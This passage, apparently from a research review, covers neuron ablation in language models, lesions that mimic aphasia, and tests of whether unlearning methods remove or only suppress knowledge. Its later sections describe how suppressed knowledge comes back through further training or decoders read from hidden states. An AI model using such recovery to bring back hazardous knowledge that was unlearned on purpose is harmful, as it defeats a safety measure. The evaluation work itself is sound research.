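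Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt template. To check whether this explained the overlap, Han and colleagues had a computer sort the tasks into four groups, first by shared neurons and then by the similarity of their prompts. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. The grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, and the best grouping by wording scored 0.39. GPT-2, an old and much smaller model that fails the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language tasks and the rest. Similar wording probably explains some of the overlap, but not all.

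### When the swap misleads

Swapping activations can make a model fail an addition test even if it can still add. If every relevant neuron took its value from 86 + 16, the model would correctly add those numbers and answer 102, but this would be marked wrong because the expected answer is 101.

The swap can also make other domains look unharmed. When the researchers ablate language neurons during an arithmetic task, they set each one to the value it would have for the alternative sum. A neuron that only tracks grammar has nearly the same value for both sums, so the swap hardly changes it. The tiny loss of accuracy therefore shows that language neurons don't carry the difference between the sums, but not that the model could add without them.

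Using zeros or averages avoids both problems. Han and colleagues compared the three methods on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the accuracy lost in other domains:

| Domain of the selected neurons | Swapped (points) | Set to average (points) | Set to zero (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
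| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The difference between domains remains, so the model can handle the other domains without these neurons. But the losses within a domain are much smaller, at 1.5 to 8.5 points. Switching off 0.1 per cent of the neurons selectively weakens an ability but leaves most of it intact.

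Ablating more neurons removes more of the targeted ability but also does more damage to other abilities. When the researchers swapped 5 per cent of the same model's neurons, it lost 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in other domains. The loss within a domain was therefore 2.6 times the loss elsewhere, compared with 9.0 times when they swapped 0.1 per cent. The neurons that matter most for a task are fairly specific to its domain, while lower-ranked neurons serve several domains.

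The neurons selected for all four domains also lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language has many in early layers too. Removing a whole layer would therefore damage several domains. If the model is modular, its modules are scattered sets of neurons rather than separate regions.

### Why would modules form?

Nobody designed these models with separate parts for grammar and arithmetic. One theory holds that specialisation saves the brain energy because fewer nerve cells have to be active at once. Training does not penalise a language model for activating many neurons at once, so Han and colleagues think a different pressure leads its neurons to specialise.

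The researchers suggest that the specialisation reduces interference. To predict the next word of a detective novel, a model may have to reason about motives and bullet trajectories at the same time, and overlapping codes would disrupt each other. Interference could also occur during learning, when an update that improves arithmetic could disrupt grammar if both used the same neurons. The researchers also cite an earlier image network that developed two subnetworks as it learned to recognise both faces and objects. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested only fully trained models, so it shows that the specialisation exists but not what caused it.

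The dissociation also doesn't show what the selected neurons do. Like the pathways in Plaut and Shallice's reading network, the neurons selected for formal reasoning may have a different function from the one the scores suggest, such as processing the numerals and symbols that many of those tasks share.

### Giving language models aphasia

Other researchers choose which parts of a model to damage by comparing models with people who have aphasia. In Broca's aphasia, people speak in short, effortful and often ungrammatical phrases. In Wernicke's aphasia, they speak fluently but say little that makes sense. If a model had separate parts for grammar and meaning, damaging one or the other might reproduce these two patterns.

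Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried this on OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE has 64 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. The researchers trained copies of both models on the speech of patients with each type of aphasia and identified the components that contributed most to the learning. They then damaged up to 2 per cent of the components in the original models, which in OLMoE is about 20 of 1,024 experts.

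The targeted lesions lowered the models' scores on a clinical language test more than random lesions of equal size did. This shows that the chosen components mattered, but not that their role was specific to one syndrome. A random set of experts may include many that the router seldom uses, and damaging those would have little effect. A fairer comparison would be with lesions to experts that the router uses as often as the targeted ones but that have no special link to aphasia.

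In OLMo, Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores. In OLMoE, Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that language functions are more separate across experts. But the score combines four abilities into one measure of severity, so the gap could mean only that one set of experts was more important. They have better evidence from a separate analysis, where the experts linked to each syndrome had more distinct grammatical profiles than the corresponding neurons in OLMo. They also acknowledge that routing may account for some of the apparent separation.

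Researchers disagree about how closely damaged models resemble patients. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set parameters to zero in five models of about a billion parameters each and examined 112,426 outputs. Every symptom they looked for appeared, but mostly in proportions unlike those seen in patients. In contrast, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that damaging a picture-naming model can reproduce the complete error profiles of individual stroke survivors. However, the model substituted similar-sounding words, such as "mat" for "cat", much less often than the patients who mainly made that error.

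Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, attribute the exception to the model's design, since it selects among written tokens and has no stage for assembling speech sounds. They predicted that the pictures that led to errors of meaning in 88 patients would also do so in the damaged model, but that errors of sound would not match in this way. Across 175 pictures, the correlation between model and patients was between 0.32 and 0.50 for six of eight response types. It was about 0.1 and not significant for the other two, similar-sounding words and unrelated invented words. The mismatch for similar-sounding words was already known, so only the mismatch for unrelated invented words was a new prediction.

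In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) map a language model's errors onto the human brain. They trained a statistical model to predict the location of patients' brain damage from the kinds of errors they made, then gave it the errors of a damaged language model. In about two thirds of the conditions, the predicted damage resembled that of patients with similar errors more than expected by chance. But the link between errors and brain areas comes entirely from the patient data, so any sufficiently human-like set of errors might produce the same result. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the language model is organised, and Fridriksson and colleagues don't claim that the brain and the language model share a mechanism.

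### Do different syndromes need different heads?

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) directly compares the lesions for the two syndromes. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained on patients' transcripts labelled each answer as resembling healthy speech, one of three groups of aphasia, or a "model scramble", such as a phrase repeated over and over.

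To find a lesion, the researchers first switched off each attention head alone and ranked the heads by how much this made the answer resemble the target syndrome. They then switched off more and more heads together, in ranked order, until the classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5. Finally, they restored every head they could without losing the effect. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. One lesion of 101 heads made Llama-2-13B-chat answer in broken fragments, although its output still included a claim to know the story.

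In 13 cases, the researchers found both a Broca and a Wernicke lesion for the same model and task. The two lesions shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller one. The 13 pairs shared 517 heads in all, about three times the 165 expected by chance. The overlap varied from 3 heads in one pair, hardly more than expected by chance, to 220 in another.

Part of this overlap comes from how the search orders tied heads. Many heads change nothing when switched off alone, so they tie in the ranking, and the program adds them in the same order for both syndromes. Without these heads, the lesions still share 383 heads, compared with an expected 156. If switching off a head makes an answer more Broca-like, it usually makes the answer more Wernicke-like too.

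In Llama-2-13B-chat, the Broca and Wernicke lesions for the Cinderella task shared 37 heads, while the Broca lesions for the Cinderella and sandwich tasks shared only 28. The two lesions for the same syndrome were therefore no more alike than the two for different syndromes. Switching off only those 28 heads did not make the answer to either task Broca-like, so they are not a grammar module that both tasks use.

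Broca and Wernicke lesions also produced the targeted syndrome in only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts. Because the search can try thousands of lesions on a single answer, it may find one that produces the syndrome there by chance, much as a few of Juola and Plunkett's random lesions happened to cause opposite deficits. Testing on new prompts is a good safeguard against such accidents, and these lesions failed that test. Han and colleagues' neurons passed a similar one, since they affected tasks not used to select them.

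Even if switching off heads can't isolate the difference between the syndromes, the models' activations do represent it. The researchers computed a direction for each syndrome by subtracting a model's average activations for healthy speakers from those for patients. When they added a direction to an undamaged model's activations, the classifier labeled 67 of 153 answers to new prompts as the intended syndrome. The Broca and Wernicke directions were very similar, with median cosines of 0.79 to 0.90, and only a small remaining part distinguished them.

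### Losing an ability or losing facts

Most of this evidence concerns abilities, such as making a verb agree with its subject or working out what someone believes, but making a model forget a person or a recipe means removing facts. None of Han and colleagues' 46 tasks tests a body of facts such as chemistry or one person's life. Some tasks require facts, for example that charcoal absorbs light, but the experiment doesn't show whether the ablated neurons stored those facts or helped the model choose its answer.

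The scoring might also miss neurons that store facts. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Meng and colleagues had found that MLPs mattered most at the last token of the subject's name.

The aphasia lesions did lower scores on a test of facts. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tested the damaged models with multiple-choice questions on general facts and world history. In the two Llama-2 models, lesions found with the Cinderella or sandwich task reduced accuracy on history from about 70 per cent to between 20 and 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The models probably didn't lose all their knowledge of history and nothing else, because most lesions also impaired performance on simple tests of comprehension and repetition. The low history scores could reflect lost knowledge,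 an inability to read the questions, or an inability to pick a letter.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They used a gradient-based score to pick out a few neurons for each fact. Suppressing these neurons made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The result suggested that engineers might erase a fact by switching off a few "knowledge neurons".

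Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They showed that the same methods can also change how a model expresses grammatical patterns. They argued that the MLP weights store complex patterns of text, which don't amount to knowledge. The practical lesson doesn't depend on accepting their definition of knowledge. If suppressing a neuron makes "Paris" less likely in one sentence, an experimenter should check other wordings and related questions before concluding that the model has lost the fact.

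### When the rest of the model compensates

An ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off attention layers while a model was recalling facts and found that later layers partly made up for the loss. This effect, called self-repair, happens within a single pass through the model, without retraining.

Suppose a head normally adds 3 points to the right answer's lead over its rivals, and a later head adds 2 points only when the first is inactive. Switching off the first head reduces the lead by 1 point, so an experimenter who measured only the final answer would underestimate the first head's contribution by two thirds. Switching off the later head alone would change nothing, so it would look useless. The experimenter would see the full 3-point drop only after switching off both heads.

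Ordinary redundancy can also cause an engineer who tests parts one at a time to miss knowledge that several of them support. In Llama-2-13B-chat, 1,305 of the 1,600 attention heads could be switched off individually without changing a word of the Cinderella story. In the successful lesions of two or more heads, no head produced the target syndrome when switched off alone.

Benchmark scores can also fail to reflect damage. Fridriksson and colleagues cite experiments in which models kept their MMLU scores after losing 40 per cent of their layers, although their predictions of ordinary text got steadily worse as more layers were removed.

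## Do unlearning methods remove knowledge or only suppress it?

A person who can't name a picture of an ostrich may have lost the knowledge of what an ostrich is, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. Many people who develop amnesia after damage to both temporal lobes later regain much of what they had seemed to forget. Similarly, when an engineer trains a language model to stop giving an answer, the knowledge may be gone or may still be in the model.

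### Lost knowledge and blocked access in patients

Warrington and Shallice proposed signs for telling lost knowledge from blocked access. A patient who has lost the knowledge should fail on the same items every time, while a patient with blocked access may fail on an item one day and succeed the next. According to *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory*, a cue that works also suggests that access is disrupted, while a cue that fails suggests that the knowledge is gone or was never acquired. *From Augustine of Hippo’s Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy* recounts that Augustine had already observed that we recognise a forgotten name when someone suggests it, so we can't have forgotten it completely.

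*The semantic storage loss score* applies both signs in a clinical test. The examiner shows 64 pictures and, if the patient can't name one, gives the first two sounds of the word, such as "os" for ostrich. Someone who has lost the knowledge should still be unable to name the picture or to match the word to the right picture.

JBR's failures were consistent in this way. On one day in June 1980, he tried twice to identify the same 40 drawings and got 68 per cent right each time. Warrington and Shallice's measure of consistency was 0.61 out of a maximum of 0.71, which implies that he got the same result both times on 36 of the 40 drawings. If his failures had been random, the results would have matched on about 22.

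The patient JBR's results for a drawing of something did not reliably predict the results for its spoken name. Warrington and Shallice concluded that people have separate visual and verbal stores, and that each can decay. Someone who believes in a single store would say instead that the knowledge was intact but one route to it was blocked. Critics therefore objected that the signs can't show whether knowledge is lost or blocked without a theory of how the brain stores it. They also found the reported cases far from compelling.

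*Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* attributes inconsistent answers and strong responses to cues to damage to the systems that control how people use knowledge. Some patients with this damage also get worse when tested repeatedly on the same few related items, because the right answer on one trial is a wrong option on the next. Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015), in *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*, looked for this effect in 21 stroke patients not selected for it. Only those with prefrontal damage got worse, so a patient can have trouble accessing knowledge without showing this effect.

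The same person can also lose some knowledge and have trouble accessing the rest. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who failed on the same items in different tasks, which suggests loss. Their accuracy on items they still knew dropped sharply when a photograph appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300, which suggests an access problem. *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation* lists four theories of blocked access and finds that none explains everything these patients do.

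Consistent failure is poor evidence that an artificial network has lost knowledge. A network with a silenced output, like the toy autoencoder that stopped reporting feature B, fails every time even though it still represents the feature. Cues are more useful, but they also supply information. The cue "Os" rules out most birds, so it could help someone who remembers very little about ostriches. Recovery tests also help networks, so researchers have to work out how much of the success is due to that help.

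### What the methods optimise

Language models learn by raising the probability of the text in their training data. Gradient ascent does the opposite for the forget set. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to an unwanted answer, a common version minimises

*L* = log *p* + *λL*ᵣ,

where *L*ᵣ is the model's error on the retain set and *λ* sets how much that error counts. Since log *p* has no lower limit, the method keeps pushing the answer down long after the model has stopped giving it. Shankar and colleagues stress that gradient ascent does not retrace the original training in reverse. It starts a new course of training that leaves much of the underlying representation in place.

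Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, borrows from methods that train chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats the unwanted answer as a rejected one and replaces log *p* with

(2/*β*) log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^*β*),

where *p*₀ is the original model's probability for the answer and *β* is a positive constant. This quantity can't fall below zero, so the push fades. With *β* = 1, once the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was, NPO pushes it down only about 2 per cent as hard as gradient ascent would.

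Representation misdirection, or RMU, changes the activations inside the model. It dates from 2024, when its inventors published it together with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. It minimises

‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² + *α*‖*h*(*x*′) − *h*₀(*x*′)‖².

Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is its value in the original model, *x* is text to forget and *x*′ is text to keep. The first term pushes the activations for text to forget towards a fixed random direction *u*, with *c* setting the distance, and the second holds the activations for text to keep near their original values.

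A model can do well on any of these objectives while still storing the knowledge, so researchers have to test whether a method removes it.

### Putting a class's features back

*Suppression or Deletion* tested image classifiers that had unlearned one class, such as birds. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find 20 to 40 features specific to that class. Switching these features off in the original network lowered its accuracy on the class by more than 80 percentage points and changed its accuracy on other classes by less than one. They then applied the original network's values for these features to the unlearned network, exaggerating the difference tenfold.

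The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class for six of the 12 methods, with the features restored at the tenth layer:

| Method | Birds, before (%) | Birds, restored (%) | Petrol pumps, before (%) | Petrol pumps, restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the other classes | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
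| Bad-T | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers conclude that most methods only suppress the class. But the restored features come from the original network, so the test mainly shows that the unlearned network's later layers can still use them. It doesn't show that the network still produces them.

The result for retraining raises another doubt. These networks began from a model already trained on a huge collection of pictures, and the researchers suggest that the features survived from that earlier training. That is plausible, but it leaves unclear why the network would choose the bird label almost every time when the retraining included no pictures with that label. Perhaps pushing features so far beyond their usual range makes every other label look unlikely. If so, the test would overstate what the other methods left behind.

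EU-K, which resets whole layers, had the best result in the study. Its zero score means the later layers could no longer turn these features into the forgotten label. Earlier layers might still detect birds, so this result does not prove that the information is gone either.

### What the hidden states still contain

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) examine the unlearned model's own activations instead of importing features from another network. They first give a mathematical reason to expect that activations can hold information that is undetectable in the output. A language model converts its final activations into one score per token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scores (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) both give 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If a secret affects the activations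 only along a direction that raises all scores equally, it can't be detected from the output.

Their theorem puts bounds on this. Let *μ* be the average position along that direction for each version of the secret, and let *ε* measure how unequally the last step treats different tokens when the activations move along it. The information about the secret in the output is then at most *ε*² Var(*μ*), while the information in the activations is at least

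½ log(1 + *N*(*μ*)/*τ*²),

where *N*(*μ*) measures the spread of *μ* and *τ*² is the variance of the noise. If the spread is 15 times the noise, the activations carry at least two bits, enough to distinguish four equally likely answers. With *ε* = 0, the output carries none. The proof treats some of the variation in the activations as noise unrelated to the prompt, although a model's activations normally depend entirely on its prompt, so the bounds describe an idealised model. The point about adding a constant to every score holds regardless.

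To see whether real models behave this way, the researchers trained a separate decoder on each layer to produce the forgotten answers. They used 80 per cent of the forget-set questions for training and the rest for testing. One question asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model's output was 2004, but the decoder on layer 28 gave the right answer, 2005. Across three benchmarks, most methods left more information in the activations than appeared in the output. RMU had done well in earlier tests with simple linear probes and multiple-choice questions, but decoders that could write free text recovered a good deal of the information it was meant to remove.

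The decoders had been trained on similar questions, though, and may have learned something useful from them. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original one. A model that never learned the facts would be a better comparison, because its decoder could succeed only through that training or by guessing.

### Neurons that work against the answer

Adding a unit that overrode the answer could make Network A deny that dogs have fur. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Erase or Hide?* that unlearning can produce something similar in language models. Much as Han and colleagues did, they used each neuron's activation and gradient to estimate its influence on the right answer. If the knowledge were disappearing, positive influences should shrink. With most methods, the larger change was an increase in negative influences, from neurons they call spurious unlearning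 neurons.

Suppose some neurons add 3 points to an answer's score and unlearning makes others subtract 3. The model stops giving the answer, but if later training happens to halve the subtraction, the answer regains 1.5 points. To check for such recovery, the researchers trained unlearned models further, either on a tenth of the forgotten facts or on unrelated instructions, and tested them on forgotten facts absent from the new training data. The table gives results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. FaithUn asks multiple-choice questions about celebrities, and TOFU scores written answers about invented authors by their overlap with the correct answers.

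| Method | FaithUn, after training on a tenth of the facts (%) | FaithUn, after unrelated training (%) | TOFU, before further training | TOFU, after training on a tenth of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 48.1 | 33.3 | 19.3 | 45.4 |
| DPO (preference training) | 31.6 | 15.3 | 19.6 | 87.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | model collapsed | model collapsed |
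| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 88.0 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 31.8 |

These FaithUn scores after unrelated training are not evidence of recovery, because none is above the level a model could reach by guessing. Each question has three options, and the researchers used only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. Every model therefore started at zero, and one that began to guess would score 33 per cent. The evidence is clearer for gradient ascent on a different model, Qwen 2.5, which scored 63.6 per cent after unrelated training. It is also clearer on TOFU, where the models unlearned with DPO and RMU returned almost to the original model's score of 90.4.

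Yang and colleagues' own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty whenever unlearning strengthens a negative influence, so training has to weaken the positive ones instead. It had the lowest recovery in almost every comparison and kept more of the other celebrity facts than the other methods. On TOFU its score still rose from 17.8 to 31.8, so it reduced recovery but did not eliminate it.

### Forgetting too much

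A model that never learned a fact should choose the right answer over a random wrong one about half the time. Yang and colleagues read such choices from the middle and late layers of a model unlearned by gradient ascent with a retain set, and the model chose the right answer only about 20 per cent of the time. Reversing its choices would give the right answer about 80 per cent of the time, so its avoidance of the answer still revealed it. With SSIUU, the model chose the right answer close to half the time.

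Yang and Yeung (2026) measured this overshoot against retrained references in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They trained small language models on two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep, and trained the references only on the set to keep. They compared the models' predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart.

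Gradient ascent and NPO were still about 5 to 7 units from the reference after the researchers tried 32 settings. Both methods made the forgotten answers much less likely than the reference did. Methods designed to restore the model's earlier state came within 2 to 4 units at the same level of forgetting. One of these trains the model to make its old predictions about the forgotten facts and its current predictions about the rest. Another calculates how the weights change when a model learns only the unwanted facts, then subtracts that change, much like subtracting an item from the two-weight memory. These two restoring methods need a copy of the model from before it learned the facts.

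Yang and Yeung then found a serious fault in the measure, which compared the models only on wordings used in training or unlearning. When they reworded the facts, models rated as adequate still gave the forgotten answers a score 2.82 units better than a model that had never learned them, making those answers about 17 times as probable. This happened with many models trained by gradient ascent, NPO and the method that restores old predictions. A model can therefore overshoot on one wording and retain the fact under another. Subtracting weight changes worked better across wordings but damaged the facts the model was meant to keep.

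Retraining the reference with different random draws typically shifted the scores of individual facts by up to 0.93 units. Allowing for this variation, 38 of 820 unlearned models were close enough to the reference on both forgetting and retention to qualify. At least one model qualified in 15 of the 45 experiments. In those 15, the selected model was on average 0.80 units from the reference on reworded facts, which is within the variation between retrained models. This is good evidence that unlearning can sometimes come close to retraining. However, 29 of the 38 models belonged to the Qwen family, where retraining varied most and the test was therefore most lenient. Only four models qualified under the strictest tolerance.

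A model with all its knowledge intact could pass the tests that looked only at its predictions. In 12 of the 45 experiments, a fixed penalty on the right answers was enough to pass all of them, because it happened to make those answers about as unlikely as they were in the reference.

### What does quick relearning prove?

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by whether further training reverses it and whether it also harms the knowledge to be kept. They unlearned scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, in 100 successive requests. The table shows what happened with gradient ascent at two strengths:

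| Stage | Mild, forget set (%) | Mild, retain set (%) | Aggressive, forget set (%) | Aggressive, retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | 65.5 | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| After unlearning | 16.8 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After relearning the forget set | 80.8 | 65.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The mild and aggressive versions both looked ruined after unlearning, but only the aggressive version was actually ruined. Its average activations had moved about 14 times as far from the original as the mild version's, so the researchers could tell the two apart before any relearning.

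The strongest evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed is the recovery on the retain set, from 14.4 to 65.2 per cent. The relearning used only the forget set, so it did not reteach the retained material, and most of that knowledge must have survived the unlearning. The recovery on the forget set, which ended above the original score, is weaker evidence because the model was trained on the same material it was then tested on.

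Reisizadeh and colleagues' results have the same problem. They used a method called SimNPO to make a model unlearn news articles, then trained it on a small part of the forget set. Afterward, the model scored 78.9 on reproducing the articles, compared with 56.3 for the original model, so at least the difference must come from new learning.

Related knowledge speeds up learning too. Someone who speaks Spanish will learn Italian quickly, but this doesn't mean they once knew Italian and forgot it. In the TOFU benchmark, the invented authors' biographies resemble each other, and Yang and Yeung report that a model retrained without a tenth of the authors already predicts the facts about them fairly well. Its error is between about 0.5 and 2, compared with about 8 for comparable questions whose answers it can't infer. A model that can already infer this much should relearn the facts quickly even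 if unlearning had removed every trace of them.

A fairer test would give the unlearned model and a retrained reference the same small amount of training on some of the forgotten facts, then measure how much each improved on other forgotten facts that it could not infer from the first set. If the unlearned model gained more, something useful must have survived. Real removal should produce equal gains, although a different test might still find a trace. Slow relearning is weak evidence of removal by itself, since Yi-6B hardly relearned anything after the aggressive unlearning had badly damaged it.

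Some recent methods resist relearning without badly damaging the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues' PARS trains a model against decoders designed to extract the forgotten text from its activations. On the news articles, its score for verbatim recall rose from 0.9 to only 26.8 after further training, while the five other methods reached between 39.5 and 78.9. It also had the lowest score on questions about the articles, 45.3 compared with at least 49.5 for the others. But it had scored 40.1 on those questions before any relearning, so the model had forgotten the wording of the articles much better than their content. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, the model's leakage score was 80.6, compared with 96.4 for the original model.

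Xu and colleagues report what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, a large loss for a method meant to be targeted. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore a model's performance. The result therefore shows that training on unrelated data doesn't restore the knowledge, but not whether training on part of the forget set would.

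## Does it help to know where knowledge is stored, or to keep it apart?

Many unlearning methods change only the weights that seem to store the unwanted knowledge, on the assumption that this does less damage to other knowledge. But the same weights can also store other knowledge, so how entangled the knowledge is may matter as much as where it is stored. Researchers have begun to test the two separately.

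### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues chose the layer that ROME edits by tracing many facts through the model and averaging the results. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked that choice by separately tracing 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. Many of these seemed to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, some in the first three layers and others in layers 16 to 20.

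Edits at a given layer generally did not work better for the facts that tracing locates there, though they should have if location mattered. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied, the correlation between edit success and how strongly tracing located the fact at that layer was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero.

With ROME, there was little variation in success for tracing to explain, because the average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8. The finding doesn't depend on ROME's high scores, because tracing also added little with other editing methods and other goals, including making the true answer less likely, which is closer to unlearning. Across all combinations of method and goal, the choice of layer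 explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to store it. An edit at one layer can then override what other layers contribute, much as an extra hidden unit could override Network A's belief about dogs. Their test measured only the model's answers, so it would count such an edit as a success.

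Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion about unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), their controlled experiments showed that changing random regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions that supposedly stored the knowledge.

### Editing the lookup

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, think that tracing often points to the wrong place. Tracing looks for parts of the model that affect the answer, but many of those only turn an already retrieved fact into the next word. Earlier work had suggested that when a model recalls an athlete's sport, certain MLP layers first add the sport to the internal representation of the athlete's name, and later parts extract it. To find those MLP layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the sport from each layer's activations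 and chose the layers where accuracy rose steeply.

They then trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the chosen parts of each model. After edits to the lookup layers, the models also gave the new sport in multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than after edits anywhere else.

The difference also appeared in a relearning test. The researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the locations found by tracing recovered up to 63 per cent of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20 per cent for models edited in the lookup layers. Some of the 63 per cent could be guesses, since there were only three sports. But classifiers could also identify the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited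 by tracing, so those models had clearly kept the information.

The lookup layers had a much smaller advantage when the task was to reassign every player of one sport to golf. In the other tasks, relearning was either too easy or too hard to show a difference between the methods.

### Putting facts in known places

Nobody knew where those models stored an athlete's sport. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, point out that checking one way of locating knowledge against another is circular, so they fixed the location in advance. They further trained two language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups supplied the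 forget set and the other three supplied the retain set.

The researchers could then measure whether an unlearning method changed the right weights. They used an AUROC, which would be 0.5 for a method that ignored the groups and 1 for one that always changed the right weights most. When the smaller model had to forget email addresses, SimNPO was the most precise of three standard methods, but it scored only 0.515. An "oracle", which combined gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, scored 0.915, as expected, because the researchers told it which weights to change. SimNPO still stopped the model from giving the addresses almost as well as the oracle did.

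The oracle's removal also lasted better, which is more informative. The researchers trained each model on other people's details, then asked for each forgotten address up to 200 times. The oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses. Models treated with AlphaEdit, or with a method that uses gradients to choose where to act, leaked many. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted as well as the oracle, even though it was poor at targeting where the knowledge was stored.

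The oracle changed the weights where the knowledge was stored. It also had little to damage there, because none of the personal details to be kept had shaped those weights. The experiment can't show which advantage helped more.

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a case where accurately locating facts hardly helped to remove them. They put invented facts in known parts of a model, and a score for locating them reached an AUROC of 0.981. Yet the part that stored a fact was the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of 36 facts. LoRA, a small set of trainable weights added alongside the originals, was the better place for 35 of the 36, though these figures imply that it stored only about half of them.

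Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. An engineer who wants to change an answer can intervene almost anywhere in the model. If the old answer must not come back, changing the weights that supply it seems to help, but the evidence for this comes mainly from tests on which sports athletes play and on invented email addresses.

### Giving biology its own weights

Engineers can decide before training where a model will learn a piece of knowledge, instead of searching for it afterward. In ordinary training, every weight has a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error on the current text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method of multiplying these gradients by a mask that depends on the text. A 1 in the mask lets the text change the corresponding part of the network, and a 0 prevents it.

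The two-weight memory shows why this makes removal easier. Suppose training on item 1, with key (1, 0), may change either weight, but training on item 2, with key (0.6, 0.8), may change only the second. Training on item 1 sets the first weight to 1. That supplies 0.6 of item 2's answer, so training on item 2 raises the second weight to 0.5 to supply the rest. The weights are (1, 0.5), just as after ordinary training, but now item 2 has changed only the second weight. Setting that weight to zero leaves (1, 0), exactly the weights the memory would have if it had never stored item 2.

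Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. The training depended on the article:

| Text | What happens during training | Weights that learn |
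|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | The whole model runs, then the program discards the gradients outside the reserved part | Reserved part only |
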